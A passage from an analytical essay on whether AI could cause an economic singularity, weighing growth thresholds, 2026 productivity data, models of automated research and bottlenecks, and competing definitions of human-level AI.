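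The choice of threshold matters most for forecasts in between. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even if the whole world grew at that rate, it would only just reach the tournament's threshold and would miss Nordhaus's and Davidson's. A threshold of 30 percent would exclude a transformation that would be obvious to anyone living through it, so 15 percent seems the better minimum.

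### How long

High growth can be temporary for several reasons, and a definition that says "sustained" should exclude them.

Recovery from a recession is the simplest case. If output falls by 15 percent one year and recovers fully the next, growth in the second year is 17.6 percent, although the economy is only back where it started. The tournament's wording avoids this because it compares output with the highest earlier year, not the previous one.

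A one-off jump is harder to exclude. Cunningham quotes a calculation by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. Cognitive work accounts for about 60 percent of the economy, so total output rises by 18 percent. Over ten years, this would add about 1.7 points to annual growth, and then growth would return to its old rate. If the whole gain arrived in one year, on top of the usual 3 percent, output would rise by 21.5 percent. That single year would meet both the tournament's criterion and Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold, with no lasting increase in growth. (Baily and colleagues also consider a case in which AI speeds up innovation, and there the extra growth does continue.)

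An investment boom can raise growth before AI has made anyone more productive, because GDP counts a data centre when it is built, whether or not it later proves useful. If spending on data centres rises from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth, less any of the increase that goes on imported equipment. If spending then stays at 2 percent of GDP, the extra growth stops. Adding another point the next year would require spending of about 3 percent, and such increases can't continue for long.

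Counting doublings handles these cases better than counting years. A ten-year minimum would be absurd for an economy that doubles every month, since it would have to grow 10³⁶-fold to qualify. One doubling is too few, because a single very large improvement could produce it. Two doublings beyond the previous peak would be a reasonable minimum, though any number is partly arbitrary. They would take ten years at 15 percent growth and a little over five at 30 percent. By this standard, anyone who says in 2026 that the singularity has begun is making a forecast, because growth that began this year could not have lasted long enough.

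### Nordhaus's six tests

Instead of waiting for the explosion, researchers can look for changes that should come before it. Nordhaus derived several from a model in which firms produce output with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, whose technology improves quickly. The elasticity of substitution matters most in this model. It measures how readily firms replace one input with the other as relative prices change. If it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on information capital as it gets cheaper, and growth speeds up. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant amount of labour, and technology that improves by 10 percent a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

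Nordhaus tested the model's predictions on US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Test | Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution of capital for labour | Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1, on an uncertain side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | A peak in the 1950s, then much slower growth | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100 percent | A rise of almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
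| Capital stock relative to output | Rising ever faster | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100 percent | A slow rise | Positive |
| Productivity outside the information industries | Rising, if official figures miss gains within those industries | No broad rise | Negative |

For the two positive results, Nordhaus estimated how far away the singularity would be. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80 percent. A straight-line projection put that around 2100, give or take 20 years. He estimated that information capital would need more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

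Nordhaus's tests are more convincing than the dates he projects. He calls the projection "primitive", and it uses a straight line for a process that is supposed to accelerate. If his model is right, the early decades will look unremarkable, and a straight line through them will put the singularity too late. The data also predate today's AI systems.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) revives Nordhaus's exercise with current data. It follows 12 US indicators, most of which update or add to his tests. The lab kept his tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital. It dropped two others because they are too hard to measure regularly, and the capital-output ratio because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. The lab argues that in an economy that could grow without more labour,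 each unit of capital would probably end up producing more output, so the ratio would fall. If so, the slow fall that Nordhaus counted as evidence against a singularity may not be evidence against one.

The statistical procedure compares each indicator's recent values with what ordinary fluctuation would produce. The researchers first fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow for the tendency of high or low values to persist. They then simulate many paths after 2019 in which the indicator fluctuates around its 2010 trend value. The indicator counts as strong evidence of transformation if its actual one-year average is at or above the 95th percentile of these simulations, mild evidence if it is at or above the 80th but below the 95th, contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th, and neutral otherwise.

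These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy consumption; capital's share of value added throughout the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
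| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation". Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong in May, and one had moved up by the time of that verdict. The lab updates the readings monthly, and its overall verdict was the same in mid-November.

Six of the 12 indicators show some evidence. If nothing had changed since 2010, each would still have a 20 percent chance of a mild or strong reading, so only two or three would be expected. But the indicators aren't independent, and the choice of 2010 as the reference point matters a great deal. Anything that has risen steadily since then tends to score highly, even if it hasn't risen any faster since modern AI arrived. The lab did this deliberately, because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself. Both of the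 strong readings continue old upward trends, so neither shows the kind of break that would date a singularity. The three indicators that measure growth in output or productivity directly are all neutral.

### Growth in 2026

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had put it at 3.4 percent a month earlier. Labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since the rebound from the first pandemic shutdowns in 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

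An annual rate for a quarter assumes that the quarter's growth continues for a year, which it rarely does. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) includes a chart showing growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Labour productivity rose by 2.4 percent over the full year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947. At that pace, productivity takes about 30 years to double.

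According to the same release, productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0 percent over the year, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. The falling share is consistent with Stanford's strong reading for capital. But one good year for corporations doesn't establish a trend, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same period.

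It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from using AI. In *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, Brown (2026) credits AI investment and consumer spending for the growth. Growth from building data centres could end when the construction boom does. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread.

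### Lags and hidden growth

The main objection to this evidence is that economic statistics may show AI's effects too late. Firms need years to reorganise around a new technology, and Cunningham cites an estimate that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting gains from AI even though most firms use it lightly or not at all. The objection is reasonable, and it makes flat productivity in 2026 weak evidence about 2036. But under the working definition, growth has to be happening already, which it isn't if there is a lag.

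Interest rates are useful here because they can react before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders demand higher returns. The Stanford researchers found yields on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds to be "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution". This would be consistent with investors giving explosive growth a modest chance, though heavy government borrowing could also raise yields.

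A different objection is that the growth has already arrived and statisticians have missed it. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, made this argument in 2015 about Silicon Valley's apps and devices. Nordhaus agrees that official figures understate progress in some products, such as mobile phones. But if better information technology were making other industries more productive, their output would rise relative to their inputs, and he found no broad rise. This answer is weaker for free services people use at home, because they aren't inputs to anything that GDP counts.

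The Stanford researchers measure that missing value by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI. The total benefit to consumers grew between July 2025 and March 2026, largely because users valued generative AI more. From March to July, the average value per user fell slightly. The benefits are real, but this isn't the pattern we would expect if an enormous acceleration were hidden in free services.

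A more general problem for this objection is how large the error would have to be. If true growth were 20 percent a year while official figures showed 3 percent, after five years true output would be 2.5 times its starting level and measured output only 1.16 times. The statistics would then be missing more than half of true output. Official figures could plausibly miss a point or two of growth, but not a singularity by any of the thresholds above.

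## What it takes for AI to drive the growth

Under the working definition, growth in world output of 15 percent a year would count as a singularity only if AI drove it. That could mean that spending on AI raises output, that AI makes workers more productive, or that AI replaces people in production and research, so growth no longer depends on the number of people. Overall growth rates could be similar in all three cases for a few years.

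### Spending, productivity and replacement

Spending on AI already contributes to growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. The forecast equals 2.4 percent of US GDP, although the companies spend some of the money abroad. Investment during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP. US real GDP grew 2.2 percent over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and AI investment accounted for roughly a fifth of that growth.

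This growth needn't reflect any benefit from using AI, though the companies expect one. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the investment projected for 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. But this is evidence only of the companies' expectations, and telecommunications companies had high expectations too.

If AI makes workers more productive, output per hour should rise most in the firms that use AI most, and the gains should outlast the construction boom. People would still be necessary, so total output would still depend on the number of workers.

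If AI replaces workers, their share of income should also fall. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed theories of what happens when AI can do essentially all work. They found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower that share. A falling share without faster growth is weak evidence of replacement, though. In the US, the share reached a record low in 2026 while growth stayed within its historical range.

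The clearest evidence that AI drives growth would be growth that continues or speeds up while human labour stays constant. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call a related case "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any increase in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. Nobody can hold human labour constant across a whole economy to test this, but AI companies could supply much of the evidence about their own research. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

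### The argument from human-level AI to growth

The argument that human-level AI would produce sustained growth needs at least five premises:

1. AI can do the tasks that people now do in production and research.
2. Copies of the AI are cheap enough to replace people.
3. Research effort then grows as AI improves, rather than with the number of human researchers.
4. New ideas don't get harder to find faster than research effort grows.
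5. No task or input that AI can't supply holds back the total.

Passing a broad set of tests mainly supports the claim that AI can do the tasks, and even that support has gaps. Much of production is physical work, and research includes tasks that no exam covers. Cunningham and colleagues report that on tests of AI research, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from a common view among researchers that AI can contribute to advanced research on its own but picks only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a burst of AI discoveries could tail off once the easy ones ran out. The paper dates from the spring, and models have improved a lot since, so AI can probably make harder discoveries by now.

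Cheap copies matter because a firm hands a task to a machine only when the machine costs less than a worker. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that when automation is gradual, the two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than workers. In the US industries they studied, the difference was at least 3 percentage points a year. They estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American private business would have lost 87 percent of its total factor productivity growth through 2023. They identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". On this account, copies that only just undercut human wages wouldn't drive growth unless their cost kept falling.

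According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), total research effort currently grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. AI's faster growth hardly affects the total as long as AI does little of the research. But if AI supplied half of all research effort and its half grew tenfold in a year, total effort would grow 5.5-fold.

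### The research equation

A faster-growing research effort doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the remaining ideas may get harder to find. Economists usually model the two forces together with Charles Jones's equation for the growth of technology, which, as Ord describes, also applies to AI research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises.

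Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. With a constant number of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. That changes if AI does the research. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power C multiplied by the software's efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with CA gives

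$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With C fixed, this is the equation $dA/dt = kA^r$ again, with r = 1 + λ − β. If λ = β, then r = 1 and A grows exponentially at the constant rate $\delta C^{\lambda}$. If λ is above β, growth is explosive, and in this continuous model A reaches infinity on a finite date. If λ is below β, the growth rate falls over time.

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies efficiency's growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$. It also makes further progress harder, which divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. If λ = 0.5, the growth rate rises by 19 percent with each doubling when β = 0.25 and falls by 29 percent when β = 1.

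Steady growth in computing power can keep A growing exponentially even when λ is below β, just as population growth can in Jones's original version. If C grows at a steady rate c, A eventually grows at the rate λc/(β − λ). If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, software efficiency eventually grows twice as fast as computing power. But AI drives this growth by itself only if it also supplies the extra chips, for example by designing them for robots to build.

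Ord cautions that this equation describes a growing number of AI researchers who never get smarter. He therefore calls it a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. This lower bound applies to AI progress, not directly to the output of the wider economy.

The equation also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are, so that going from one billion to two billion helps as much, in percentage terms, as going from ten to twenty. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the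 production line, would let more engineers work at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology.

Growth after full automation depends on how quickly that technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual growth explosion still follows. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves more slowly still, growth may only move to a higher exponential rate, which best fits the working definition. Unlike people, AI researchers can share code and start with identical knowledge, but Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time jump rather than unlimited teamwork. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion, so his argument is mostly about its timing.

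### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that growth can overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research led to over forty new drug approvals in the US in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 despite an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research. Thorstad argues that using AIs as researchers wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

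Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the research equation already includes this effect as β. Growth figures can show whether λ is larger than β, which is what matters. When progress is steady, λ/β equals the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. In Thorstad's semiconductor example, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times in 43 years. Research effort must have grown about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, to compensate for the lost productivity. That makes λ/β about 5, far above the threshold of 1. On past trends, feedback in this field would therefore easily offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas if AI could do all the research and also build the factories.

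For AI software, the ratio is closer to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes it exactly 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which would put the ratio above 1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the odds for three feedback loops. It gives about a 50 percent chance that better software could sustain acceleration alone, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips, but these are subjective judgements. The loops with the best odds are also slow, since Ord expects replacing the most advanced method of making chips to take decades.

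Thorstad has a better argument against extrapolation. Chalmers had supported the idea of runaway improvement by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a small difference in ability led to an enormous difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so we can't infer from it that such returns will continue through many rounds of improvement. Estimates of λ/β have the same limitation, since a ratio measured over the past decade might hold for the next hundredfold improvement in efficiency but fail long before a millionfold improvement.

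However, Thorstad argues against a much stronger claim than the working definition, namely that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth taking seriously. Two doublings of world output would be only a fourfold increase. His demand for extraordinary evidence is still partly justified, since the world economy has never sustained growth of 15 percent a year. He also points out that transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Physical limits like this mean that growth must end, but not necessarily soon.

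He also objects that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, he says, computers would be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which few people would claim. This objection is a problem for the claim that intelligence grows exponentially, but less of a problem for the research equation, in which A is efficiency, not intelligence.

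### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes one person 100 days, in a fixed sequence of steps, and AI takes over steps that used to take 90 of those days. Even if AI does its part instantly, the remaining steps still take 10 days. As long as a person does those steps at the same speed, the researcher can complete at most ten times as many projects as before, however much AI improves.

More generally, if AI takes over a fraction p of the original time and works s times as fast as a person, output rises by a factor of

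$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| AI's speed on its part | Output if 10 percent stays human | Output if 1 percent stays human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times human | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 10 times human | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold |
| 100 times human | 9.2-fold | 50-fold |
| Unlimited | 10-fold | 100-fold |

A tenfold rise across the whole world economy would equal more than sixteen years of growth at 15 percent, or over three doublings, so this one-off gain could easily be mistaken for sustained growth. For exponential growth to continue beyond it, the human share of the original work has to keep shrinking, and the next tenfold rise requires cutting that share from 10 percent to 1 percent. High test scores may not show where the limit is, because an average can hide the one weak area that slows everything else.

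Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to AI improving itself. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can run faster and the rest can't, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. He adds that better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and that nobody could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Jones and Tonetti build a gentler version of this limit into a model of the whole economy. They assume that tasks are "weak links", meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If every task but one were free and unlimited, the remaining task would still keep output finite. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth speeds up only once AI has automated the vast majority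 of the weak links.

In the simulations, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for at least 50 years. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In a more extreme version, AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has. Incomes then become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060, because the last weak links limit growth until then.

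*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that the combined feedback from several sectors can make growth explosive, even if no sector could sustain an explosion alone. In its model, better software supplies more AI workers for chip research, better chips then run more AI workers, and higher output pays for more of both. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

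In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research would help about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods. But both the 13 percent figure and the six-year simulation depend on the assumption that there are no weak links. They agree that weak links matter in reality, but argue that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

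The two sides therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Both expect growth to accelerate and think the remaining human tasks could hold it back, but they disagree about how quickly those tasks will disappear. The six-year figure shows what could happen without bottlenecks and shouldn't be read as a forecast. The 2.5 percent figure is based on the assumption that future automation will follow the pattern of past automation, and AI that could do every human task would be the best reason to expect a break from that pattern. Even then, costs, regulation and the time needed to build physical equipment would still be constraints.

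### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI's contribution should show up first in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates from 2026. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly four times. According to another report, engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

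These figures measure different things, and most are people's own impressions, but they may be more consistent than they look. For example, if writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the bottleneck formula gives an overall gain of only 1.8-fold. Cunningham and colleagues find the numbers hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

Cunningham and colleagues then work out whether this is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. On their assumption that λ/β is 1, software efficiency can keep tripling every year only if research effort triples too. Tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points, so each point has to make research about 15 percent more productive for research effort to triple. They estimate the actual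 gain at around 9 percent per point, based on engineers' reports since the launch of AI coding agents. At that rate, tripling efficiency raises research effort only 1.9-fold, so the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

This verdict depends heavily on the figure for efficiency tripling, which comes from a study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the whole development process improves tenfold a year. Using that estimate in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the required gain to about 7 percent per point, so the current 9 percent would be more than enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than the threefold a year they assume, and if it is growing much faster, the required gain goes back up. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing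 used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Current AI progress also relies on large outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies grew roughly two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. If hiring and chip purchases stopped, we could see much more clearly how much of the progress AI could sustain alone.

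### Human-level AI without growth, and growth without human-level AI

An AI could pass every test in a broad set while world output kept growing at 3 percent a year. Each copy might cost more to run than a worker earns, or laws and slow-moving firms might keep it out of most jobs. This is why Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that AI could automate and research that it actually does automate. The need for physical experiments might also hold back everything else. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament evidently had obstacles like these in mind.

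Human-level AI is not sufficient for the growth that the working definition requires, because a high price or a legal ban could prevent that growth without making the AI less capable. If the bottleneck were instead a skill that the tests had missed, the AI might not be human-level after all.

It may not be necessary either. An AI could do outstanding AI research but fail tests of everyday physical reasoning and be unable to learn an ordinary office job. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own, particularly in work where answers are easy to check. If broad capabilities didn't follow, AI companies would report rapid progress while the economy hardly changed.

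Narrow progress could also reach a limit. If a piece of software already achieves 50 percent of the best possible performance, AI can at most double its performance. If training a model requires two processes and AI speeds up only one of them, the other soon takes up nearly all the time. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

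In the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues, however, growth explodes when AI does all the software research but only 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere. Such a system could fail most of a broad test battery. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, so it shows only that explosive growth is possible without human-level AI.

The working definition would not count that explosion as a singularity, although the people living through it almost certainly would. Human-level AI is a separate requirement, and its presence doesn't show what is causing the growth. An AI could pass the tests while fast growth came from a data-centre boom or from a specialised system that would fail them. The definition is met only if the systems that pass the tests are driving the growth.

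## Meanings of human-level AI

Researchers have defined human-level AI in at least four ways: as AI that converses like a person, does paid jobs, has the same mental abilities as people, or learns new skills as efficiently as they do. These definitions differ on whether the AI needs a body and whether its cost and speed matter, so a system can be human-level by one definition and far below human level by another, even if everyone agrees on what it can do.

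### Indistinguishable conversation

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, and the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator makes the wrong identification as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

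Turing's test covers anything people can discuss in writing, including poetry, arithmetic and chess. It excludes bodily abilities because Turing saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty contests. The cost of running the machine is also irrelevant. Speed matters only because answering too quickly would reveal the machine, so a machine might have to hide its abilities to pass. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets an answer that is wrong by 100.

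Turing accepted that the imitation game could be unfair to a machine that thinks very differently from a person, but said this wouldn't matter if a machine passed anyway. Failing the test therefore proves little. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Position: Levels of AGI* that passing the test is not enough to identify an AGI, since language models already pass some versions.

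### Paid jobs

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wanted something more practical and proposed an "employment test" in a 2005 passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes. AI programs would pass by being able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress. The test includes physical work, since Nilsson's lecture slides list housekeeping cleaner as well as computer programmer among the jobs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as harder than two others that also need a robot: making coffee in an unfamiliar house, and earning a university degree in the same way as human students.

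OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Outperforming humans is a higher bar than Nilsson's standard of acceptable work, but AI has to meet it only for "most" work. The definition doesn't mention cost or speed, and it's unclear whether it covers physical labour. Morris and colleagues think it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, but that is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2018.

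Job-based definitions measure something with obvious consequences, but market value is a poor guide to ability. An AI might displace workers because it is cheap, even if it does the work worse. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an extreme case from leaked documents, in which Microsoft and OpenAI made $100 billion in profits a condition for declaring AGI. A popular product could earn that much without being close to human level, and a human-level system might never earn it if competition kept prices low. Fletcher and Khan also describe a test from Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, that measures ability more directly. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once AI could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

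The strictest job-based standard comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in late 2023. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes physical ones, but not those where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The machines only have to be feasible, not adopted. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), used the same phrase for a much lower standard, which only required machines to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, regardless of cost.

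Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked about tasks and occupations in separate questions. The combined forecasts gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. This makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The forecasts are now out of date, but the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had a gap of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but mention that people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations.

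### Cognitive abilities

Most definitions of AGI are about cognitive tasks, which Morris and colleagues take to mean non-physical tasks. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind who helped popularise the term AGI, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, developed this into a scale. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A system has to meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues think "competent" best fits most earlier ideas of AGI, and in September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as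 "emerging".

Cost doesn't affect the rating, because the scale measures what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. Speed doesn't affect it either, though Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend measuring speed separately. Speed can matter, since a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time, but they don't treat it as a purely mental ability because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

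The "competent" level is more demanding than it sounds, because Morris and colleagues compare the system on each task only with adults who have the relevant skill. A system that matched the median translator, programmer and accountant in their own fields would already have a wider range of skills than almost anyone alive.

The scale is less precise about breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale classes every system as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality instead. An AI reaches the fourth level if it can work in most human cognitive domains, and the fifth only if it can do everything people can do in all of them.

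### Minimal and full AGI

Legg now distinguishes two kinds of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, and superintelligence lies beyond both. Much of the disagreement about whether human-level AI exists could come from people meaning different kinds. The ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage drew up, which include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, are close to a test for full AGI.

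In 2023, Marcus accused Legg of lowering the standard for AGI. Legg had just defined AGI as "better than typical human performance" on virtually all cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and added that some people now wanted a standard that most humans wouldn't meet. Marcus replied that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic, because a calculator is supposed to be right every time. His own earlier definition required "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and he recalled no controversy when he put it to Legg in 2022.

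The accusation is only partly fair, since Müller and Bostrom had compared machines with a "typical human" years earlier. Marcus's point about reliability is stronger. An AI could score higher on average than a typical person and still occasionally make bizarre mistakes that hardly any person would. It is unclear from Legg's 2023 wording whether such a system would count.

### Learning new skills

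Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects the idea that skill is evidence of intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program needn't have any such ability, because its developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes roughly

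$$\text{value of the task} \times \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in question. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how much the system has to go beyond what worked in training. If the simplest solution from training also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing.

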